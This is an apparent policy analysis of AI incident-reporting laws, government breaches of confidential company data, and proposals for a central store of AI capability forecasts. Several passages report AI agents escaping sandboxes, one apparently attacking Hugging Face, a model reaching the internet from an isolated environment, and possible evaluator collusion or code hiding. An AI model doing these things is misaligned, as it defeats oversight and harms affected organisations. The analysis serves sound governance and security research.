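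The EU had the stronger claim to a report. The Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release, and gives a company five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, but it could still have argued that the breach wasn't serious enough to report, since the AI Act defines a serious incident mostly by its harm. The Commission also could not fine anyone for violating these duties until 2 August, about two weeks after the breach became public.

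The table compares what each law would have required if the breach had met its conditions. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. The deadlines run from that day.

| Law | Applied in July 2026? | Recipient | Deadline | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes, but the breach arguably did not qualify | California Office of Emergency Services | 4 August | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
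| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | New York's new AI office | 23 July | Same as California |
| SB 315 | Not yet in force | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | 23 July | Date, why the incident qualifies and a short description |
| EU Code | Probably | The EU's AI Office | 25 July | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, with further detail in later reports |

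OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July, sooner than any of these laws would have required it to tell an official. A Californian report would also have added little to the announcement. Arnold and Llerena list questions the state reports would leave unanswered, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A government needs these details to judge how worried to be. An escape from a poorly secured sandbox suggests that OpenAI should fix its testing, but a government would learn much more about the model if the sandbox had been well secured.

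The reporting conditions leave a more serious gap for theft. If a foreign state copied the weights of a frontier model, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to a death, an injury or a catastrophe. By then, officials would have lost their best chance to warn likely victims. Arnold and Llerena want companies to report theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed. The EU's Code already treats the theft of weights as a kind of cybersecurity breach, with the same five-day deadline.

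SB 53's protection for whistleblowers is slightly broader than its reporting duty. Under the whistleblower rules, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident if it causes any loss of property. The law also protects safety staff who tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. An employee could therefore tell officials about something the company had no duty to report.

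Arnold and Llerena recommend wider reporting, but would ask less of companies in the first days. A developer could send a brief notice while it dealt with the incident and a full account afterwards. Regulators would have the power to update the list of reportable events and to investigate when a report left out something important. Starting with a brief notice seems better than asking for a detailed report immediately, because a rushed report is likely to contain mistakes and could help an attacker if it leaked before the company had fixed the problem.

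### What companies promise in their own frameworks

A company can promise to tell a government more than the law requires. In the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied for most of 2025, Anthropic promised to notify a relevant part of the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections, the company's standard for models without seriously dangerous abilities. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said only that the company would "aim" to share information with appropriate authorities if a model reached one of its critical capability levels and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

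These promises apply under very different conditions. Anthropic's would require it to tell the government that a model was dangerous enough to need better protection, even if the company had that protection ready. Google DeepMind's covered only a model whose risks it had not yet dealt with, so a company that trusted its own safeguards might never have to report anything.

For SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria, based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the field's youth can't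 fully explain the low scores.

The scores cover all of risk management, and telling governments is only a small part of that. They also measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less in practice. Some findings are still relevant to disclosure. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them, so a regulator who hears that a model's risk is "acceptable" learns little. Most companies also left themselves the same loophole as the Seoul commitments, by using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important steps, including a pause in development.

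Under SB 53, this wording has legal consequences because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes. If a company writes that it "will" notify the federal government within ten days of finding a dangerous capability, California can sue when it doesn't. If the company writes that it "may consider" doing so, it has promised almost nothing. The law may therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear, so the first lawsuits will affect how much companies are willing to promise.

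### The Commission's first requests

Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission request documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. During the previous year, the AI Office received information from companies and held technical discussions with them, but it couldn't yet penalise a company that refused to answer.

The Commission used the new power within weeks. By 26 August, it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The questions concerned safety, security and how the companies train their models. The requests followed several hacking incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright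 practices* describes the requests as the first use of the Act's enforcement powers.

Companies now have a strong reason to answer, since the Commission can fine a developer that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It is less clear how quickly the AI Office can use the answers. In the spring, after the news about Mythos, a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. With more than 30 companies to assess, the office has little more than one safety employee for each, and those staff also review frameworks, model reports and incidents.

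If the companies answer fully, the AI Office will hold descriptions of security at more than 30 AI developers. Some of the officials who can read those descriptions can also read the companies' estimates of when their next dangerous models will arrive.

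## How well do governments protect sensitive company information?

The offices that receive reports from AI companies are too new to have much of a record. Older agencies have held company secrets for decades, and intruders have got into several of them. Three American cases are useful because an AI regulator could end up holding information similar to what each agency held. One had financial results that would move share prices, another had security plans for dangerous sites, and the third, a bank regulator, had its correspondence with the banks.

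### Earnings results in EDGAR

American companies file their financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, through a system called EDGAR. The SEC publishes most of these filings. Companies can first send a test file to check that the system will accept the real one, and some test files contained results that the companies had not yet announced.

In 2016, a Ukrainian hacker allegedly got past EDGAR's login controls, copied test files and passed them to traders, who had to trade before the companies announced their results. The SEC (2019) accused the traders of trading ahead of at least 157 announcements between May and October 2016 and making at least $4.1 million, or about $26,000 per announcement. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the hacker took "thousands" of test files, so most were probably worthless to the traders. Two traders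 and a company that one of them controlled later settled, according to the SEC's *Three Traders Settle Fraud Charges in Edgar Hacking Case* (2020).

Companies should have put made-up numbers in their test files. An unnamed source told Reuters, in a story that Fortune (2017) carried, that only "a couple" had used real ones, but the SEC's later count of 157 announcements suggests that the mistake was much more common. The source also said that the SEC should have protected the test files as carefully as real filings because some companies would make this mistake. An AI company could make a similar one by attaching a training curve to a forecast when the regulator had asked only for a date and a probability.

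The SEC's technical staff discovered the software flaw in 2016 and took steps to fix it. Jay Clayton became chairman in May 2017. According to his statement in *Making Sense of the SEC Data Breach* (Kimpel, 2017), he heard about a possible intrusion only that August, through an investigation by the enforcement division. He told the public on 20 September, about 11 months after the last of the alleged trades.

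In July 2017, before the intrusion became public, the Government Accountability Office reported other weaknesses at the SEC, which did not always fully encrypt sensitive information, ran unsupported software and had not finished installing a system to detect intruders (Fortune, *SEC Fails to Take Some Basic Cybersecurity Precautions*, 2017). Hoecker (2018), the SEC's inspector general, reported in *The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* that some of EDGAR's preventive controls were missing or did not work as designed, and that the agency had no effective process for handling incidents. His office made 14 recommendations.

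Afterwards the SEC strengthened EDGAR's defences and stopped asking for social security numbers and dates of birth on several forms that didn't need them. The second change may matter more in the long run, since nobody can steal information that the agency never collected. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2024 Independent Evaluation SEC Implementation of the FISMA of 2014* (2024), carried out by outside auditors, still found room to improve the agency's basic controls, its training of staff with special access and its handling of certain incidents.

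Hoecker also described a weakness that AI regulators could easily share. The SEC hires outside experts for its investigations and gives them confidential material. His office checked 21 of these contracts and found that more than half of the 113 people who had worked on them had either signed no non-disclosure agreement or signed one only after starting. On one contract, 11 people had signed an average of 305 days after they began work. The office found no case of unauthorized access to the material given to experts. But an AI regulator with few technical staff will need many outside experts, and supervising them involves harder tasks than getting agreements signed.

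### Security plans for chemical plants

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tells other federal agencies how to keep hackers out. It also ran the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which collected reports from plants that held dangerous chemicals. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the reports could cover which chemicals a plant had, how it stored them, where its defences were weak, and what fences, alarms and computer security it used. Of the three stores, this one held the information most similar to the descriptions of AI companies' security that the EU's AI Office has requested.

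The tool also held personal details of 506,191 people whom companies had submitted for terrorism checks, according to a notice to Congress by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department. Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) attached the notice to a letter to the agency.

On 19 January 2024, CISA ordered federal agencies to protect themselves against flaws in Ivanti's remote-access products. Between 23 and 26 January, an intruder broke into the Ivanti device that guarded CISA's own chemical tool and used the device several times over about two days. CISA told Grassley that it had complied rapidly with its own order. It learned of the problem from a security researcher and a vendor, then took the system offline.

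CISA said publicly that it had encrypted everything in the tool and had found no evidence that the intruder got beyond the Ivanti device or copied any data. The notice to Congress was less reassuring. CISA could not rule out theft "with a high degree of confidence" because it had limited visibility into what it called an "antiquated" system. That limited visibility makes the lack of evidence of theft much less meaningful. There were also copies of the encryption keys in the same environment, although CISA said the design would have hidden them from the intruder.

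Nobody has shown that the intrusion harmed a plant or a person. DHS rated the risk to the people in the files as moderate. As of April 2024, it had not identified the intruder, though it said the tactics matched those of state-backed hackers. CISA has since offered those most at risk 18 months of identity protection. In March 2025, Grassley was still asking for the results of the technical investigation.

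CISA could have avoided some of this exposure. The programme that collected the reports had expired in July 2023, six months before the intrusion, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft*. CISA didn't need to keep half a million people's details on a system connected to the internet, though it may have had a legal duty to keep the records or may have hoped that Congress would renew the programme.

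CISA (2024) dated its formal warning to the plants 20 June, although the press had reported the intrusion in March, as The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* recalls. CISA could not write directly to the people it had vetted, because it had never been allowed to collect their addresses. Collecting less information can therefore make it harder to warn people after a breach. An AI regulator would have less trouble warning companies, since it would know which ones had sent it reports.

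### The bank regulator's email

The breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 American banks, lasted much longer than the other two. On 11 February 2025, Microsoft warned the OCC of unusual activity between an administrative account and staff mailboxes. The next day, the OCC confirmed that someone had been reading its email, and it shut the account down.

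The breach began in May 2023 according to Sagalow (2025), writing for S&P Global, or in June 2023 according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tech Monitor. Either way, it lasted about 20 months. Bloomberg's sources said the intruders accessed more than 150,000 emails.

In its first public notice, on 26 February, the OCC (2025) said the incident involved a "limited number" of email accounts and that there was no sign of any effect on the financial sector. On 8 April, it told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition. Its acting head, Rodney Hood, blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" and referred to internal warnings that staff may have missed. The OCC wrote to bank chief executives on 14 April, 62 days after Microsoft's warning.

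Besides balance sheets, banks send their examiners cybersecurity reports, assessments of their own weak points and letters about secret terrorism and espionage investigations, according to Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*. In mid-April the OCC had not told the banks whether the intruders who breached its systems had seen the cybersecurity material. An attacker could use that material as a guide to breaking into a bank, so the uncertainty alone was a problem for the banks.

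Robertson and colleagues report that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then paused electronic sharing with the OCC. Sagalow, citing press reports, says Bank of America did the same. Citigroup, which was under tighter supervision after earlier failings, kept sending everything. David Weber, a former OCC lawyer, called the banks' decision "historic" and saw it as a breakdown of the agency's authority to examine them.

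During the pause, OCC examiners who worked inside the banks could still read files there, and banks could deliver papers or flash drives by hand. Companies with legal duties to report also can't withhold information for long. But most AI companies' dealings with the US government are voluntary, so after a similar breach they could stop sharing, and the government would have no quick way to make them resume.

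The OCC reset its passwords, tightened its email system's settings, increased its supervision of the contractors who ran that system, and hired outside firms to check the portal that banks use to send files to the agency. Ten months later, in February 2026, an independent researcher reported a flaw in the portal and related systems. Either the earlier check missed the flaw or the flaw appeared afterward.

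The OCC responded better this time. It fixed the flaw within a day and suspended the affected systems while staff reviewed months of activity logs (OCC, 2026). It concluded that only the researcher had accessed the systems and that no data had been taken. CISA could not rule out data theft from its chemical tool, largely because it had worse records of activity there.

| | EDGAR | Chemical tool | Bank regulator's email |
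|---|---|---|---|
| Length of access | Alleged trades ran from May to October 2016 | About two days | About 20 months |
| Who raised the alarm | SEC staff found the flaw | A researcher and a vendor | Microsoft |
| Taken or read | Thousands of test files | No evidence of theft, but CISA can't rule it out | Reportedly more than 150,000 emails |
| Harm shown | At least $4.1 million in alleged illegal profit | None | None from misuse, but some banks restricted sharing |
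| Time from discovery to formal warning | At least 8 months | 146 days | 15 days for a vague public notice, 62 for a letter to banks |

Such delays would be harmful in AI. Suppose a forecast says that a company will have a dangerous model in five months, and a thief copies the forecast on the first day. A warning as slow as CISA's would reach the company at about the time the model was ready. By then, the thief might already be trying to steal the model.

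The EDGAR case also gives a rough idea of how good the SEC's defences were. The alleged gang seems to be the kind of criminal group that RAND's SL3 should stop, so a company with SL3 protection would probably have made its secrets less secure by sending them to the SEC in 2016.

### Stores that seem to have done better

Three breaches can't show how often governments lose company secrets. Hacked agencies are more likely to make the news than agencies that keep their files safe, so choosing cases from the news makes governments look worse than they are. However, some agencies with clean records have intruders they haven't noticed, which makes governments look better than they are. For example, the OCC's email would have looked secure in January 2025 because the agency hadn't yet detected the intrusion.

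Confidential aviation reports are perhaps the best-known success. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have reported safety problems and their own mistakes to NASA, which passes the lessons on to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA is not the regulator and can't punish anyone. Its staff send back the part of the form with the reporter's name on it and keep the rest with names and other identifying details removed. NASA has received well over a million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents and crimes.

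AI regulators can copy only part of this. They could make companies more candid by having one office collect sensitive reports and another issue fines. But removing names protects pilots because there are hundreds of thousands of them. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a report that gave a model's size, abilities and expected date would identify its developer even without a name.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, relies more on leaving information with the country that holds it. Its standard agreement, from the early 1970s, limits the agency to requiring the minimum information it needs. A country can keep particularly sensitive designs on its own premises if inspectors can examine them there. This seems a better precedent for protecting an AI company's training methods than the aviation scheme.

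However, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the mid-2000s and used them to prepare answers to inspectors' questions. A company that knew what its regulator suspected could prepare in the same way, so the regulator needs to protect its own notes as well as the company's files.

### What AI changes

All three breaches happened before AI systems were very good at hacking. In June 2026, an unnamed American official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by The Siasat Daily, that Anthropic's Mythos model had found flaws in highly sensitive US government systems within hours. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies were testing the systems together. The official added that the model could not necessarily exploit the flaws that quickly.

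Senator Mark Warner made a stronger claim at a hearing on 11 June. Citing the head of the National Security Agency, he said the tool had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. The agency declined to comment. Warner's account is secondhand, while the official spoke anonymously but drew a careful distinction, so the official's version is safer to rely on. That version is still alarming, because these systems should be much better defended than an office that collects quarterly summaries from AI companies.

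After finding a flaw, an intruder still has to work out how to exploit it, get past other defences, find the right files and copy them without anyone noticing. The test, as the official described it, is evidence only about finding flaws. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence about the later steps because OpenAI's agents carried out a real attack, but their target was a company rather than a government.

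There is less evidence about OpenAI's agents and government sites. In late September, the company disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026). Its chief executive said that a review of how the agents use the internet during training and evaluation was under way. Unexpected contact doesn't show that the agents broke into a site or found a flaw, but it means that agencies now have to consider visits from AI agents that nobody deliberately sent.

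Defenders can use the same models. An agency that lets a model search its systems can fix the flaws it finds before an attacker exploits them, which was the purpose of the Mythos test. In June, after the US government restricted the use of Anthropic's latest models by foreign nationals and Anthropic switched them off for everyone, more than 100 cybersecurity experts warned against taking such tools away from defenders. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they are right that other models are about as good, attackers have comparable tools too.

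AI will probably help attackers more against old and unusual systems. The flaw in EDGAR was in custom software that only the SEC could repair and few outsiders had reason to study. Obscurity used to offer some protection because skilled people were expensive to hire, but a model can examine unfamiliar code for much less. Attackers' speed is a problem even for common products. CISA issued its order about Ivanti's products only four days before the intrusion into its own device, and attackers now work much faster than they did a few years ago.

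A small new store for AI reports could avoid the worst of this. It would have few users and no outdated software, and its staff could test it with the best available models before the first report arrived. A new agency that uses its parent department's email system would have none of these advantages.

### The offices that now receive AI reports

More is publicly known about the institutions that receive AI reports than about the systems they store them in. One of these institutions, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's cloud service and read the Commerce Secretary's email. Microsoft was mainly at fault, but a company's confidential message in that inbox would have been just as exposed.

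The office of the Illinois Attorney General, who will receive incident reports, suffered a ransomware attack in 2021. New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the state's AI office, has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks and insurers since 2017, so its officials should at least know what good security looks like. California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to protect reports on internal AI use from unauthorised access and to share them only with staff who have a specific need to know, but it lets the office choose the technical measures.

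The EU's AI Office has the most to protect, because companies send it their full documents. In 2022, the European Court of Auditors concluded that EU institutions as a group were underprepared for the cyber threats they faced. The EU has since adopted a regulation setting common security rules for its institutions, so this judgement may be out of date.

US federal law requires an independent evaluation of each federal agency's security every year, and inspectors general often publish the results, which helps outsiders assess the agencies. Published evaluations showed that the SEC's programme fell short of "effective" in 2018 and still needed work in 2024. The federal law doesn't cover state agencies' own systems. If California, New York and Illinois don't publish similar evaluations, AI companies will have a reasonable excuse for making their confidential summaries as short as the law allows.

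## How would a central store of AI forecasts work, and could it be made safe?

No regulator seems to run a forecast repository, a single store of capability forecasts from several companies. The EU's AI Office probably comes closest, since companies that sign the Code of Practice send it estimates of when they will build more dangerous models. A regulator with a repository would put such estimates in a common format, compare them, and later check them against what happened. But a thief who got into the repository could learn what every leading company expects to build.

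### What companies can add to public forecasts

Experts forecast AI progress in surveys, and members of the forecasting site Metaculus answer groups of questions on subjects such as AI safety and Chinese AI chips. These forecasters mostly work from released models, published research and past trends. An AI company also knows how its unreleased models score on tests, when its next training run should end, and whether its latest small experiments worked.

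What insiders at AI companies know is most useful for predicting the near future. If Shlegeris is right that all of it gives them about two and a half months of foresight, a company has little advantage in predicting 2035. But a cyber agency that had the same knowledge could get a lot of software fixed in that time.

Companies already publish some forecasts, though officials would find them hard to use. In September 2026, in *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It gave no probability of meeting this target, and a company can set a target it has little chance of reaching. OpenAI also said it had already built an "automated research intern", but it based this on its own measurements. Jack Clark of Anthropic came closer to giving a forecast. The Decoder reported in May that he saw about a 30 percent chance of an AI system building its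 successor with no human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60 percent chance by the end of 2028. An official would learn almost nothing from either company's statements about what a particular model will be able to do next spring.

### Abaluck's proposal

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Abaluck (2026) proposes that AI models, rather than the companies, make the forecasts. A government agency or its contractor would build several AI "evaluators" on top of frontier models. The evaluators would have read-only access to every frontier company's code, training runs and research notes. Each would separately estimate the probability of particular disasters, such as a biological attack, over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if a company went ahead with its plans. A dashboard would show how these probabilities changed.

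If the risk passed a set threshold, the regulator would step in. Abaluck thinks the most natural response is to pause frontier development while people audit the company. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. He prefers this to rules that take effect when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, because the demonstration may come too late or the tests may measure the wrong thing.

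Abaluck does not propose a threshold. He says that a risk of human extinction above 10 percent within a year would require immediate action, but most of the difficult decisions would be about much lower numbers. He also suggests that a regulator might combine several risks by taking the largest, which could greatly understate the danger. If five unrelated disasters each have a 4 percent chance, the largest risk is 4 percent, but the chance of at least one is about 18 percent.

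A forecast can trigger regulation only if its wording is clear. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* shows that vague promises in companies' safety frameworks make this difficult. Its author wanted to ask forecasters whether companies would break their promises, but Anthropic, for example, had promised security that would make it "unlikely" that non-state attackers could steal its models' weights, without defining "unlikely".

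Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting market such as Polymarket, and he lists five things each forecast must specify. The table shows his example beside an invented forecast that a cyber agency might want.

| What the forecast must specify | Abaluck's example | An invented capability forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | A company completes the training run it has planned for January 2027 |
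| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | The model finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a major web browser in at least 5 of 10 attempts |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | 1 May 2027 |
| Place and population | People anywhere in the world | Tests by government staff at the company |
| The model's causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or the access contributed substantially | The model works without human help |

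Government staff could settle the invented forecast in days. Abaluck's example would be much harder to settle because investigators might never find out whether the attacker had used GPT-7. If OpenAI added the safeguards, nobody could score that forecast.

Abaluck would therefore also have the evaluators forecast more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark results and smaller security incidents, so that people could measure their accuracy. A government preparing its defences may find some of these forecasts more useful than the disaster probabilities.

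### How accurate are AI forecasters?

Abaluck's evidence comes from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that scores forecasts of real events. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

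The best AI models of 2025–26 scored better than the best of July 2024, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.013). Abaluck concludes that the newer models forecast about as well as the median member of the public, but less well than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The comparison with people is indirect because the human forecasters answered only the July 2024 questions. Abaluck linked the two periods through two AI models that both took part in six rounds in 2025.

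ForecastBench also did not test whether a model can use a company's code and research notes to make better forecasts, and the proposal depends on that ability. Abaluck acknowledges this and wants to find out first whether evaluators with inside information can beat public forecasts of things like release dates and the scores of unreleased models. Until AI models match superforecasters, he would supplement their forecasts with less frequent ones from superforecasters.

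Even a good record of forecasting release dates would be little evidence that an evaluator can forecast disasters. If evaluators made a hundred separate forecasts of 1 percent, about one disaster would follow if they were right, and about three if the true risk were 3 percent. Nobody could safely collect enough cases to tell the difference. A high risk forecast from an evaluator therefore seems a good reason to send human inspectors, but a weak reason to stop a company's work automatically.

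### The access is worth more than the forecasts

A thief would gain far more from the evaluators' access than from the dashboard, because evaluators could read every frontier company's code, training records and research notes, which would contain most of the industry's algorithmic secrets. Read-only access prevents an evaluator from changing a file, but anyone who can read a file can usually copy it.

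Abaluck recognises part of this problem, noting that Anthropic might be able to reverse engineer OpenAI's code if a copy of Claude could read all of it. He would therefore run the evaluators in highly secure environments with no outgoing network connection. The only outputs would be the probabilities and sealed records that explain them to the regulator.

The sealed records could undo much of this protection, because the explanation for a forecast can reveal a training method. After a few years, the regulator would have an archive of every company's most important methods. It would be safer to leave each record at the company it describes and let officials read it there.

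The isolation could also fail. In an Anthropic test, researchers told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to escape an isolated computing environment and contact a researcher. It reached the internet and emailed him, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. OpenAI's agents later escaped from their sandbox, apparently without being told to. Evaluators built on similar models would need very strong containment, especially if they could read every company's secrets.

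Abaluck also worries that evaluators might collude with the models they assess. He would use several evaluators of different origins and not tell the companies which ones. This makes collusion harder, but it also lets more systems read the secrets, and a company can't check the security of an evaluator it isn't allowed to identify.

### One store or five?

A store that held only forecasts would be a less attractive target, but it would still concentrate the risk. Suppose each of five companies has a 10 percent chance each year of having its forecast file stolen, and the five risks are independent. The chance that all five files are stolen in the same year is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent.

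Now suppose that a government store holds copies of all five files and has its own, independent 5 percent chance of a breach. The new risks are:

One particular file leaks: 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%

All five leak: 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.00001) ≈ 5%

Each company's risk rises by less than half, but the risk of losing everything becomes about 5,000 times larger. The table also includes a third arrangement, in which each company's copy goes to a separate government store with an independent 5 percent risk.

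| Where the files are | One particular file leaks | At least one leaks | All five leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the companies | 10% | 41% | 0.001% |
| Companies and one shared store | 14.5% | 44% | 5% |
| Companies and five separate stores | 14.5% | 54% | 0.006% |

Keeping the forecasts in separate stores almost removes the danger that all of them will be stolen at once, but makes it more likely that at least one will leak. For bare forecasts, this seems a good trade. A thief with all five could learn which company is ahead, and therefore which one to rob, while a thief with one would learn only what that company expects. The benefit depends on the stores being really separate. If one agency ran all five on the same software with the same administrators, an intruder who got into one could probably get into the rest.

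These numbers are invented, and the 5,000-fold increase depends mostly on the assumption that thefts from the companies are unrelated. But the companies share software and suppliers, and the same states want to steal from them. Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance each year that a single flaw or spying campaign exposes all five. A government store would then raise the yearly risk of a total loss from 2 percent to about 7 percent.

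The 5 percent risk of a breach at the store matters just as much, because it accounts for almost all the risk of losing every file in the original example. If the store's risk were 1 percent, the risk of losing every file would fall to about 1 percent, but the record of breaches at American agencies gives little reason to assume such good security. The calculation also assumes that an intruder takes every file. A store could make that harder by encrypting each company's file with a different key and keeping the keys elsewhere.

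If officials deleted each forecast after three months, an intruder who broke in for two days would get only the latest ones. Deletion would do much less against an intruder who stayed for 20 months, as one did at the bank regulator, and read each new file as it arrived. Officials also need old forecasts to find out which companies predict well.

### What could go wrong without a theft

A company that writes its own forecast may change it to please the regulator. If a forecast above 5 percent brings a pause, a company whose honest estimate is 6 percent may report 4 percent.

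Scoring forecasts can slightly discourage companies from reporting lower probabilities than they believe. Suppose a company believes there is a 70 percent chance that its next model will find serious software flaws. Its expected Brier score is 0.21 if it reports 70 percent and 0.30, which is worse, if it reports 40 percent. But a company would accept a worse score to avoid an expensive delay. Regulators would need many forecasts to show that a company consistently reports low numbers, so they would also need an inspector's independent estimate.

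Under Abaluck's plan, the company would not choose the number, but it could still hide evidence from the evaluators. He suggests regular audits to check that the information is complete. Penalties for deliberate concealment could include large fines, a ban on training frontier models and criminal charges. The models a company is developing might also hide code, and he doubts that anyone can entirely prevent this.

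A leaked forecast could also move share prices. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters story, reports that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations and may soon sell shares to the public. Abaluck would test the evaluators partly on their forecasts of how a company's valuation changes after it releases a model. Those forecasts would be among the most useful in the store to a dishonest trader. The agency should test its evaluators on other events and ban staff who can see forecasts from trading in AI companies' shares.

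Rivals who learn of a company's forecast could race to match it, for example by cutting their own safety tests. Kokotajlo doubts that such news makes companies race much harder, but a regulator can easily avoid the risk by not showing one company's forecast to another.

Industry averages give only partial protection because there are so few companies. If a company reports 30 percent and sees that the average of all five is 50 percent, it can calculate that the other four average 55 percent. If the dashboard shows the highest forecast, every company below it learns that someone else is ahead. Publishing broad ranges, or publishing the averages after a delay, would reveal less.

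### Sending inspectors instead of collecting files

A government could leave the evidence at the companies and send people to read it. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. The industry calls these outsiders *embedded evaluators*.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the most generous so far. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question them. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR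 researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators keep inside the largest banks. When some American banks stopped sending files electronically in 2025, such inspectors there kept their access to the files.

OpenAI's first agreements, signed on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, are narrower. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see source code, training data and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. But none can read Slack, where employees message one another, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"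 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons.

OpenAI replied that there is no standard yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements as credible and useful but concludes that they don't meet Altman's promise. That seems right, since an ordinary employee can read Slack and talk to colleagues without permission.

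An inspector could check the test results and training curve behind a forecast without the full access an employee has. But if researchers privately expect a big jump that the official forecast leaves out, their messages may be the only written record of that expectation.

Companies worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The Reuters story describes two precautions under discussion: company staff would watch the evaluators at work, and nobody could work inside two companies at the same time. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, they worked under escort on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

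These rules would suit inspecting forecasts quite well, because an inspector needs to take away only a probability, a date and a short judgement. But keeping each inspector at one company makes it harder for them to compare companies, and that comparison is one of the main reasons to have a repository. A central office could still compare the inspectors' results if they all answered the same questions, with all five of Abaluck's parts fixed in advance.

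Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. METR is also the closest thing to a shared holder of company secrets. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies gave it access that included their internal models' raw reasoning. An evaluator with that much access can become a central store even if nobody planned it.

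Secrecy also made METR's work harder. A member of METR's staff wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the team had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to the risk of AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. It could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a very small group at METR could discuss all the evidence, and new considerations came up once they could talk to more people. A regulator that lets only two officials see a forecast would have the same problem, since fewer people could spot a bad assumption.

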